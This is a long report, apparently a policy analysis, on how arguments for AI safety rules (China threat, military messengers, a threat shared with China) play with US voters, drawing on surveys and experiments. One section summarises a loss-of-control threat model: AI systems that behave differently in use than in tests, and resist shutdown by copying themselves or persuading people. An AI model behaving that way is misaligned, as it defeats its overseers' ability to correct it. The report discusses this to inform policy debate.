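The study included no message about China, espionage or stolen models. The closest theme to the security framing was weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to "a security-oriented worldview". The result is the best evidence in the three studies that security arguments have a particular audience on the right, but it is weak because terrorists or a reckless company could build such weapons as easily as a hostile state, and the theme scored only modestly overall.

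The computer picked the messages at random, but it did not divide respondents into groups that read different arguments. Everyone saw a mixture of themes, and there was no control group, which is a common limitation of message tests. The rankings are also relative, so one of the 18 messages would have come first even if respondents had found them all unconvincing. An argument about war could also rank third, below one about jobs, and still persuade more people to write to Congress.

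Trippenbach and colleagues present the test as "experimental validation" of their case that campaigners should start with everyday harms. Their abstract says that the existential risk theme did worst in every demographic group, but in their results it came worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They attribute its weak performance to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and difficulty with dangers they have never experienced, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that these mechanisms affect opinion about AI.

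The low ranking of existential risk is compatible with the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which more than 80 percent of both parties wanted Congress to deal with the loss of control. A person can agree that a danger is serious when a pollster raises it and still find the argument about a grandchild more compelling when four arguments compete. Campaigners who want votes in Congress may need the most compelling argument more than they need agreement that the danger is serious.

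### A test of the China framing

To settle whether talk of China persuades Republicans to support safety rules, researchers would ask everyone to judge the same proposal, such as compulsory tests before companies release their most powerful systems. One group would read only a description of the proposal. Each of the other groups would also read one reason to support it: that it prevents accidents, that it stops foreign spies from stealing or sabotaging American models, or that it keeps AI under human control. Without the group that reads about accidents, the researchers could not tell whether a rise in support came from the mention of spies or from reading any good reason at all.

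Half of each group should also read the racing argument, because a security message that works on its own may fail against it.

Experiments need to randomise the messenger separately from the message. Researchers can do this without inventing quotations when politicians of both parties say the same thing. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States* used the similar language of the Trump and Biden administrations about China, and randomly varied which messenger respondents saw. Researchers could do the same for AI rules with Hawley and Blumenthal, who have a joint bill.

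Support for testing is already around 70 percent in both parties, so a message has little room to raise it when a question merely asks for approval. A question that also stated a drawback would be more sensitive to the message. A conjoint experiment could measure the trade-off by randomly varying the safety rules in each proposal and how far ahead of China the proposal would leave the United States. This would show how much of that lead Republicans and Democrats would each give up for a given rule.

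GovAI's two statements on military investment and cooperation would be good questions to add, because they would show whether a security message that increases support for testing also makes people more eager to race. Polls don't usually check this. A question about loss of control could detect any fall in concern about misalignment, and asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether the effects last.

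Such an experiment has to be large, especially if it compares the parties. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, each group needs about *k* × *p*(1−*p*) × (2.8/*d*)² people, where *p* is the level of support, and *k* is 2 for an effect within one party and 4 for a difference between the parties' effects. The figures in the table are for one message and a control group, with support near 50 percent, where opinions vary most.

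| What the experiment should detect | People in each group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point effect among Republicans | 400 | 800 Republicans |
| A 5-point effect among Republicans | 1,600 | 3,100 Republicans |
| A 10-point difference between the parties' effects | 800 | 3,100 of both parties |
| A 5-point difference between the parties' effects | 3,100 | 12,500 of both parties |

Each additional message requires another group of respondents from each party, and weighting an opt-in panel further increases the sample needed. An advocacy group that can pay for only 1,000 interviews would do better to interview Republicans alone and show half of them the security message. It would learn nothing about Democrats, but it would have a good chance of detecting an effect of nine points or more on the voters it most wants to reach.

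## Experiments on foreign threats and security framings in other policy fields

Researchers have tested warnings about China mainly for their effect on views of foreign policy, and have tried national-security arguments on people who doubt climate change. In a 2023 experiment, a warning about China made both Republicans and Democrats more supportive of tough policies towards Beijing, even when the other party's president delivered it. The warning did not reduce their dislike of each other. The climate experiments gave mixed results, and in one the security argument angered many of the sceptics it was meant to persuade.

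### Whether a warning about China unites the parties

Some scholars argue that a foreign enemy makes politicians and voters set aside partisan differences, citing the Cold War. But the Cold War's effect is hard to isolate, because around the time of the Soviet collapse, southern states were also moving to the Republican Party and Congress was changing its rules. The political scientist Rachel Myrick therefore ran a survey experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019, which she published in 2021. A fifth read no warning. The rest read a summary of a real intelligence report, which said that China was expanding its military influence, spying on Americans and able to attack power grids. Half of these readers were told that the warning came from nonpartisan experts, and the other half were told that it came from the Trump administration and saw a picture of Trump.

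Among people who read the experts' version, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they considered China was about a third as wide as among people who had read nothing. Trump's version doubled the gap, because it alarmed Republicans but not Democrats. It also roughly doubled the gap in willingness to use military force against China, adding about nine points. Myrick concluded that politicians who play up a foreign threat may deepen division at home.

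Eddy Yeung and Weifang Xu repeated the test in September 2023 for *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States*, and added President Biden as a messenger. They randomly assigned 3,335 Democrats and Republicans to four groups. One read nothing. The others read that the risk of conflict with China was the highest since the Cold War, and that China was doing three things:

- building a military to offset American superiority
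- using its intelligence services to steal information, which made it the top threat to American technological competitiveness
- using subsidies and trade policy to favour its own firms

The warning came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, depending on the group. Intelligence reports under both presidents had made these claims. Readers spent at least 20 seconds on the text and wrote a few sentences about it. Everyone then rated four policies on a five-point scale.

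The table shows how much each warning raised average support, in points on that scale, compared with the group that read nothing. Yeung and Xu adjusted the estimates for age, education, ideology and similar characteristics. Each Democratic figure is the sum of two of their estimates.

| Policy | Biden's warning: Republicans / Democrats | Trump's warning: Republicans / Democrats | Experts' warning: Republicans / Democrats |
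|---|---|---|---|
| More military spending | +0.18 / +0.12 | +0.23 / +0.03 | +0.19 / +0.16 |
| Less scientific exchange with China | +0.05 / +0.29 | +0.13 / +0.15 | +0.06 / +0.24 |
| Much less trade with China, even at a cost to consumers | +0.06 / +0.18 | +0.21 / +0.09 | +0.07 / +0.28 |
| Financial support for strategic industries | +0.20 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.17 | +0.19 / +0.34 |

All 24 figures are positive. Republicans moved towards tougher policy after a warning from Biden, and Democrats did so after one from Trump. One strong Democrat wrote that they trusted little that came from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

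The shifts are small, however. A rise of 0.2 points is equivalent to one reader in five moving up a single step. The warnings also left most of the gap between the parties in place. Without a warning, Republicans scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than Democrats on the first three policies.

Yeung and Xu say the two parties moved largely in parallel, but their sample was too small to show that the parties moved equally far. The margin of error on the difference between the parties' responses is about 0.2 points, as large as most of the effects. Trump's warning moved Republicans more than Democrats on three of the four policies, and the experts' warning moved Democrats more on three of the four. Myrick had found a stronger version of this pattern, so the two experiments may conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

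Only one of the twelve differences between the parties was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Biden's warning moved Democrats further than Republicans on scientific exchange, which narrowed the gap on that policy. With twelve comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

### Why the two experiments differ

Yeung and Xu attribute the difference between their results and Myrick's to timing. They argue that by 2023 the parties largely agreed that China was a threat, so a warning from the other side no longer provoked people. In Myrick's survey, Democrats who read nothing averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale of agreement that China threatens the United States, and Republicans who read nothing averaged 4.7. In 2023, the averages for these groups were 5.1 and 5.7.

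Myrick had also asked about more drastic steps, including military force, but Yeung and Xu doubt that this explains the contrast, since the parties were about as far apart on the policies Yeung and Xu asked about as on Myrick's. Another possible explanation is that Trump was president in 2019 and out of office in 2023, and Democrats may accept a warning more easily from a former president than from a sitting one who would act on it.

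Both explanations give reason to doubt that the 2023 result would hold now. Trump is president again, and far fewer Democrats call China an enemy than in 2023. Yeung and Xu warn that their findings may not apply where the parties disagree about the threat.

The warnings raised support for tough policies without measurably raising the sense that China was a threat. Many readers probably believed that already, and the text may have worked by reminding them of it. Such an effect could fade once people turn to something else. Neither experiment questioned people again later, but Myrick found that real foreign crises narrow the partisan gap in presidential approval only briefly. Within two years of the attacks of 11 September 2001, that gap had reached its widest point up to then.

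### Whether a threat makes partisans like each other

Neither experiment clearly reduced hostility between the parties on any measure. Myrick asked people how warmly they felt towards each party's supporters. Yeung and Xu also asked about the other side's character, whether its party deserved trust, and how comfortable people would be with its supporters as friends, neighbours or in-laws.

In *Us And Them*, Schwartz and Tierney (2025) found that a vivid account of a foreign threat reduced polarisation only when readers also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat. Those readers also became more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. In another online experiment, with 1,403 Americans, a reminder of Russia's invasion of Ukraine modestly reduced dislike of the other party.

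### Government powers in the name of security

Compulsory testing would give the government new powers over companies, so opinions about government power are a closer guide to opinions about AI rules than opinions about military spending are. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) examined opinions about government power in a YouGov survey of 3,281 American adults in October 2023. Respondents read nearly the same warning that Myrick had used, but here it came from a think tank described as nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning.

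Participants then answered six questions on seven-point scales. Three were about technology: whether they would back a politician who wanted to ban certain social media platforms for national security, whether the authorities should inspect social media content more often, and whether to prosecute Americans who use banned foreign software. The other three were about barring people with foreign ties from political office, letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on security matters, and limiting immigration from unfriendly countries.

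The hypothesis was that people would accept more restrictions when the warning came from their own side. The answers did not bear it out, but the party labels did have some effect:

- **Platform bans.** Republicans who read the Democratic-leaning version were about 0.4 points less willing to back a ban than Republicans who read the nonpartisan version. When the source was nonpartisan, they had been clearly keener on a ban than Democrats.
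- **Inspecting social media.** The parties agreed when the think tank was nonpartisan. When it had a party label of either kind, Democrats became the more willing.
- **Ignoring the Supreme Court.** Republicans were less willing than Democrats to allow this, and the gap was widest when the think tank was Republican-leaning.

Biden was president at the time, and bin Oslan suggests that a party label reminded people who would hold the new powers. He proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested separately. But it would fit the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which Democrats were much less favorable towards existing tests by Trump's officials than towards a bill in Congress.

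The experiment cannot show whether a Chinese threat makes voters give up liberties at all, because every participant read a warning. Bin Oslan acknowledges that a think tank is a much weaker party signal than a president. Participants also did not have to write about the text afterwards.

### Security framings of climate change

Climate campaigners tried the security framing long before the current debate about AI. They hoped that conservatives who ignored environmental arguments would listen to military ones.

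In December 2010, researchers randomly gave each of 1,127 Americans a news article about climate change that stressed the environment, public health or national security. They had already sorted the respondents into six groups by their views, from the "Alarmed", who wanted action, to the "Dismissive", who denied the problem was real. Readers clicked on each sentence that made them hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, while the security article produced the least hope and the most anger.

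The Dismissive and the neighbouring "Doubtful" group, the conservative-leaning readers campaigners most wanted to reach, were angriest at the security article. Two sentences about national security angered them most. One said the Pentagon considered global warming a "key issue" likely to harm American security, and the other called limiting warming a "win-win". The researchers suspected that these readers either resented an attempt to link a cause they rejected to a value they cared about, or did not believe the claim.

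Anger is an ambiguous measure because the Alarmed also reacted most angrily to the security article, and they were presumably angry about global warming. Only about 60 of the Doubtful and 50 of the Dismissive read that article, and the researchers did not compare readers with people who read no article.

Later experiments disagree about whether the security framing works on Republicans:

- *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* compares framings based on national security, human rights and the environment. None of them changed opinion overall, and there was some evidence that such framings lead Republicans to consider climate policy less important.
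- Gainous and Merry, in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, compared three kinds of security argument. The strongest was about dependence on energy, and it had a positive effect on Republicans and a negative one on Democrats.
- *A Call to Arms for Climate Change?* (2020) reports that conservatives express more concern when members of the armed forces make the security argument.

The positive results came from a specific argument or a trusted speaker, so "national security" may be too broad a label to test. Fear itself does not seem to be the obstacle, since *Bridging the climate change divide* (Rode and Ditto, 2021) cites a review of many experiments that found a robust positive effect of fear on attitudes. But people who think a danger is invented will not fear it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, concludes that stressing the threat of climate change has too often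 failed to produce action, while the usefulness and risks of stressing the threat from China are both growing.

### From climate and foreign policy to AI

A security framing suits AI better than it suited climate change, because fewer Republicans deny that the problem exists. Sustainable Brands' *Framing the Climate Conversation* describes a survey from about 2016 in which 95 percent of liberal Democrats and 47 percent of conservative Republicans believed in global warming. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, the parties were only five points apart on the risk of losing control of AI, though the wording encouraged agreement.

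The security argument is also more direct for AI than for climate, because a campaigner can point to the risk of a foreign hacker stealing a model instead of having to explain how warming harms national security.

This advantage may not last. Trump has called warnings of an AI catastrophe a hoax, and Republicans who come to agree with him would resemble the Dismissive in 2010. Telling them that AI safety is really about beating China might then annoy them. AP-NORC's poll of September 2026 already found the parties about 25 points apart on whether AI is advancing too fast.

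The energy result also suggests that a security argument can reduce support among Democrats. An argument that wins some Republicans and loses some Democrats could leave total support for a rule unchanged, and the lost support might matter more in a Congress with Democratic majorities. Yeung and Xu's data are more encouraging, because Democrats became more hawkish after all three warnings. A similar rise in support in both parties would help a bill even if the gap between them did not close.

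The greatest uncertainty is which bills an argument about China would help. Yeung and Xu's experiment tested support for military spending, limits on trade and science, and aid to industry, none of which restricts American developers. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment on AI did not test safety rules either. Limits on scientific exchange resemble the denial argument, while aid to strategic industries is closer to the racing argument. Trump's warning raised Republican support for aid to strategic industries by 0.31 points, the largest rise among Republicans for any policy.

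## Former military and intelligence officials as messengers

Some climate campaigners found that conservatives listened more readily to a security argument when members of the armed forces made it. Advocates of AI rules also recruit retired officers and former Pentagon officials. Experiments suggest that such speakers can make a danger seem more serious, especially to Republicans, but there is little evidence that they increase support for a law. In the 2026 midterms, the two advertising networks funded by AI money mostly relied on party loyalty instead.

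### Whom voters trust

In June 2026, 61 percent of Americans said they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The share was 20 percent for large technology companies, a record low, and 9 percent for Congress. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by phone, and Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026) gives the margin of error as four points.

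Republicans trust the military far more than Democrats do, but the gap is new. The 2024 figures below are calculated from Gallup's 2025 figures and the change from the year before, both reported by Deseret News (2025).

| Gallup's question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the military, 2024 | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| Confidence in the military, 2025 | 88% | 44% | 44 |
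| Confidence in military veterans, June 2026 | 84% | 61% | 23 |
| Trust in people with military experience as elected leaders, June 2026 | 91% | 70% | 21 |

By June 2026 the gap between Republicans and Democrats on the military had reached 46 points. It opened when Trump returned to office, so the answers of many people probably depend on who commands the armed forces.

Democrats view individual veterans more favourably than the military as an institution. Gallup explains in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese, 2026) that people tend to rate groups more favourably than the institutions they belong to. With Honor, a veterans' group, worked with Gallup on the questions about veterans, and the result for elected leaders includes respondents with "a fair amount" of trust, a looser standard than the other questions used. Even so, a retired officer who speaks for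 herself probably alienates fewer Democrats than one who seems to speak for the Pentagon.

Ninety-two percent of people aged 65 and over would trust an elected leader with military experience, compared with 58 percent of those under 30. Older Republicans are also the voters most hostile to China, so a retired general who warns about China appeals most to people who already agree with him.

None of these figures covers former intelligence officials, who have a particular credibility problem with Republicans. In October 2020, 51 of them signed a letter saying that the release of emails attributed to Joe Biden's son Hunter looked like a Russian operation. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the signatories' security clearances revoked. A former CIA director may therefore carry less weight with Trump's voters than a retired colonel.

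### Officers' advice on the use of force

*Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) is based on a randomised survey experiment, conducted in the summer of 2012 with 5,500 American adults, on how military advice affects support for using force abroad. Learning that senior officers opposed using force cut support by 7 percentage points, and learning that they favoured it added 3, according to CNAS (2013), the think tank that published the study. Officers' views had the most influence on Republicans.

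In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) conclude from a series of experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews that senior officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions.

These effects are probably close to the most that AI campaigners could hope for, because officers are the recognised experts on war and most have no such authority on software. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect a three-point gain reliably, more than four times the entire sample of a typical advocacy poll.

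Officers' opposition changed more people's minds than their approval did. If that held for AI, a retired general would persuade more people by arguing against a reckless AI race than by endorsing a bill on AI testing. No experiment described here has tried either message.

Golby and colleagues warned that their findings could tempt politicians to seek endorsements from senior officers and so politicise the military. They wanted Congress to hold more public hearings where officers could give measured advice, rather than have officers keep quiet. The partisan gap in Gallup's figures suggests that the military would now be easier to politicise, and an officer who already looks partisan adds less credibility to a cause.

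Whether a speaker outside party politics can move opinion also depends on the issue. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on subjects that included climate change, the use of force and the rise of China. On some issues any expert could shift opinion, even one from the other side, but on others only messages with a party label did. Guisinger and Saunders had expected this because they theorised that when an issue is polarised, people take in information only from their own party.

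Voters still seem willing to listen to experts on AI testing, since most in both parties support it. But if Republicans come to share Trump's view of AI dangers, a retired admiral may persuade fewer of them than a Republican senator would.

### Military speakers on climate change

The closest test of a military speaker on a contested domestic policy was run in July 2018 and reported in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019). The researchers recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read an appeal to cut emissions through renewable energy. One version warned that climate change threatened national security, through migration and conflicts over land and water that could end in war. The other warned of environmental damage from flooding, drought and wildfires.

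The researchers also varied who made the appeal: unnamed "groups", military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or climate scientists. This made ten combinations, with about 185 readers each. The table shows how much the average answer changed when the same appeal came from military leaders instead of unnamed groups.

| Belief, and the scale | Security appeal: Republicans / Democrats | Environmental appeal: Republicans / Democrats |
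|---|---|---|
| Climate change threatens national security (1–5) | +0.47 / +0.28 | +0.13 / +0.57 |
| Climate change threatens the environment (1–5) | +0.01 / +0.17 | +0.17 / +0.10 |
| Support for clean-energy laws (1–7) | +0.13 / +0.15 | +0.16 / +0.04 |
| Human-caused climate change is a hoax (1–7) | −0.61 / +0.19 | +0.54 / −0.04 |

When the security appeal came from military leaders, Republicans took the threat more seriously, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but their support for the laws it promoted hardly changed. The second result is imprecise because only about 57 Republicans read each version of the security appeal. Its margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the study could have missed a useful gain.

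Without a named source, Republicans who read the security appeal rated the threat to national security at 2.1, lower than the 2.5 among those who read the environmental appeal. Attributing the security appeal to military leaders raised the rating only to about 2.6, roughly the same as for the environmental appeal without a named source.

Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The researchers marked a result as significant if it passed a one-sided test at the 10 percent level in either direction. Even if no source had any effect, about 11 of their 56 comparisons among Republicans would meet that standard, and 14 did. Only two of the 16 figures in the table, +0.47 and +0.57, pass the stricter test that most researchers use.

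Republican leaders produced the largest change among Republicans. When these leaders made the security appeal, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research was almost one point lower on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans' belief that climate change is a hoax was 0.6 points higher, though that result is weaker. The researchers suggest that speakers gain credibility when they take a position their audience does not expect. On this evidence, Hawley may be a better messenger to Republicans on AI testing than a general whose politics they do not know.

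A field experiment shows that similar messages can work outside a survey. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues showed online videos about climate change for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included evangelicals and retired military personnel, according to The Journalist's Resource. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points, based on surveys of 1,600 residents before and after the campaign. Because the campaign mixed its speakers, the veterans' contribution is unknown. People who understand a danger also may not support a law against it, and Bolsen and colleagues found no measurable increase in such support among their readers.

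### Former officials on both sides of the AI debate

Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, now heads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, the advocacy arm of the AI Policy Institute. When the institute published its polls of competitive House districts and Senate states in early 2026, he said that powerful AI "requires safeguards and it cannot fall into the wrong hands". The institute says its purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, but Beall combined safety rules with the denial argument and did not mention loss of control.

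He was more explicit in June 2025, when he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted the United States to win the race for commercial and military advantage, but he thought no country could win a race to build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

Other former officials have warned about superintelligence without mentioning China. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed the Statement on Superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. They listed national security among their concerns but named no rival country. Rice also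 served in Biden's White House, so Republicans may see her mainly as a Democrat.

Former officials have also backed the racing argument. In 2021, twelve of them, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta and former intelligence director Dan Coats, urged House leaders to delay antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies, arguing that the bills could help China. POLITICO reported that the signatories had ties to the technology industry. A similar letter against AI testing would be easy to organise, since AI companies already employ such people. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic, which supports stricter rules, set up its own council of former defence and intelligence officials a year later. Voters who see former officials on both sides may discount them or follow the one who shares their party.

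There is some evidence that a messenger can lead readers to see an issue as a security threat even when the message doesn't make that argument. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, the environmental appeal did not argue that climate change endangered national security. Democrats who thought it came from military leaders still rated the danger to national security 0.57 points higher than those who read it from unnamed groups, but rated the environmental danger about the same. They seem to have inferred that if military leaders were worried, the problem must be a military one.

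A retired general who warns about misalignment might leave listeners more worried about AI as a weapon but no more worried about systems that escape their developers' control. That may be enough to win support for government testing, which can cover both dangers. It helps less with rules that only make sense to someone who worries about loss of control, such as a limit on building systems smarter than people.

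### Access to lawmakers

Credentials help former officials reach lawmakers. Beall appeared before a committee that deals with China, where a Pentagon background is an obvious qualification, and used the occasion to talk about uncontrollable AI. Polls don't measure this benefit, and persuading a few committee members can matter more than shifting public opinion by three points.

But a hearing shows only that lawmakers were willing to listen. In July 2025, twenty national security experts and former officials, including Trump's former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote to the commerce secretary to oppose the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The administration issued the export licences the following month. The signatories had about as much standing on the subject as anyone outside government, but they did not change a decision the president favoured.

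The evidence that former military and intelligence officials can persuade voters therefore comes from experiments that found modest effects, and none of those experiments were about AI. There are examples of these officials reaching lawmakers, but it is hard to tell whether any of those lawmakers would have acted differently without meeting them.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaign advertising could have tested these speakers on a large scale. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums for political spending if they act independently of candidates, competed over AI policy. Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would constrain innovation, and has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action supports safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI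 Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries.

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for Bellingcat and found that they often did not mention AI, the issue behind them. Leading the Future funded an ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". An ad for a Utah Republican, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), used Trump's own praise of her. The ads' writers evidently thought a party label or the president's name would help a candidate more than a general's support.

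At least one ad mentioned China. Gober's ad referred to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", and a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 airing it, Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) reports. The ad made the argument for racing China but left out AI. The network's strategists use the argument more openly with journalists. In Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026), they said they wanted a national framework that "wins the race against China". But they planned to use the ads to talk about the economy and immigration, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). They would presumably have mentioned China more if they thought fear of it moved ordinary voters.

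The safety side also gave security a limited role. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), Public First Action's Republican affiliate ran ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who advocates restricting foreign access. The group asked candidates about national security risks, but also about transparency, children and jobs, and its first ad in Tennessee supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill on children's online safety.

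Security credentials could help or hurt a candidate, depending on the primary. Leading the Future spent half a million dollars on Laurie Buckhout, a former Defense Department official, who won a Republican primary in North Carolina. In New York, one of its affiliates attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat who had written AI rules as a state legislator, over his former job at the defense and data company Palantir. The ad linked him to immigration raids (Wright, *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*, 2026), although Bores says he quit over Palantir's immigration contract. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, and he lost (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

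These results do not measure the ads' effect. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, Leading the Future claimed credit for several primary wins, but a group that picks strong candidates will win often whether or not its ads work. For example, Aaron Flint, whom it backed in Montana, already had Trump's endorsement. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, where an effect on the wider electorate might have been visible.

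Public First Action could test whether retired officers add to support for a testing law. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). It could show videos of retired officers in some randomly chosen areas, videos of an unknown speaker reading the same script in others, and no video in the rest. It could then survey people in all three groups of areas and compare their support for the law.

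## Presenting dangerous AI as a threat to both the United States and China

The shared-threat framing presents the AI system as the danger and China as another country it could harm. Warnings about Chinese spies, or about China pulling ahead, treat China itself as the danger. Most voters in both parties tell pollsters they would support some kind of international agreement on AI, but Republican support depends heavily on whether the agreement sounds like the United States setting terms for everyone or like countries deciding together. Trump had long argued that guardrails would help China win, but in November 2026 he said that he and Xi Jinping would set some together.

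### Why a rival's accident is no victory

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race to build AI far more capable than people. The United States could lose. The race could start a war, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or people everywhere could lose control of whatever system came first. Past arms races carried the risks of defeat and war, but not the risk of losing control, and the case for a shared threat rests on that one:

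1. Developers cannot be sure what goals a system has learned. Training rewards what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system that does well in tests may act differently in use.
2. A system far more capable than people would have reason to resist correction, because a shutdown would defeat almost any goal it had. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.
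3. National borders would not contain such a system. A Chinese system out of control could harm Americans, and an American one could harm people in China.
4. Each country therefore gains when the other's developers are careful. As Rendall and colleagues put it, "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control".
5. A race makes carelessness more likely, since it is quicker and easier to build a powerful system without attending to safety.

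If Chinese hackers copy an American model, China gains at the expense of the United States, but nobody gains if a Chinese laboratory loses control of its own model.

None of this requires the two governments to trust or like each other. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though the two countries were aiming those weapons at each other. Americans were also safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a warhead.

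The comparison is weaker than it looks. Unlike a lock on a warhead, which does not make the warhead more powerful, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes the system more useful to its owner, which may be an army. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests.

### What both governments would have to accept

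The argument works only if leaders on both sides think the danger is real. If only one government does, it slows down alone. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and in September Trump called warnings of catastrophe a hoax. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can define something people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely a misaligned superintelligence is.

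The argument discourages racing only if leaders also fear an accident more than losing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world could accept the whole argument and still choose to race.

Another difficulty is verification, or how each side could check that the other is keeping its word. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but AI capabilities are hard to count, and current tests measure them imprecisely. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether an agreement to restrict development could be verified and whether governments would accept the monitoring. They think that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware,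 which would defeat checks based on tracking chips.

An agreement between two countries also leaves out everyone else. A 2020 count found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level AI. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the risk to everyone would depend on the least cautious one.

The importance of verification depends on what the two governments promise. The table lists the main promises they could make and what a government could gain by breaking each one.

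| Promise | What a government could gain by cheating | What the other would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | Very little | Nothing |
| Warn each other of serious accidents | It hides an embarrassment or a weakness | Its own intelligence, or an accident too big to hide |
| Test powerful models before release | Its companies release products sooner | Test results or access to laboratories |
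| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Its forces react faster | Knowledge of the other side's command procedures |
| Pause work on more powerful systems | Possibly a decisive lead | Monitoring of chips and data centres |

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. They suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. A country could even publish its own safety methods without any agreement, since it would benefit if its rivals adopted them.

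### What voters say about an agreement

Most Republicans say they want a deal with China on AI. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77 percent supported Trump negotiating one, 47 percent of them strongly, while 9 percent were opposed and 14 percent were unsure. Rocco wrote in the press release that Republicans "Want Trump to Negotiate with China on AI".

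But the question said that in face-to-face talks Trump could "force" China to accept American rules on AI. The rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". Respondents were not told what the United States might have to give up, or that China might refuse. The result shows that Republicans do not object to a deal if Trump makes it and America wins, but it is weak evidence of whether they would support one that binds both countries equally.

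A week later, Fox News asked registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. Balara reports that 51 percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose acting independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and independents split evenly. A partisan divide like this could explain why Americans on average had no preference between national and international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

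In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans favoured coordinating with allies on AI standards. The six-point gap could be due to chance.

The University of Maryland's survey was the most demanding of these because people heard the case against a proposed treaty before they gave their opinion of it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes asking 1,202 adults about a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, and have an international agency enforce the ban. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the briefing and arguments that respondents received.

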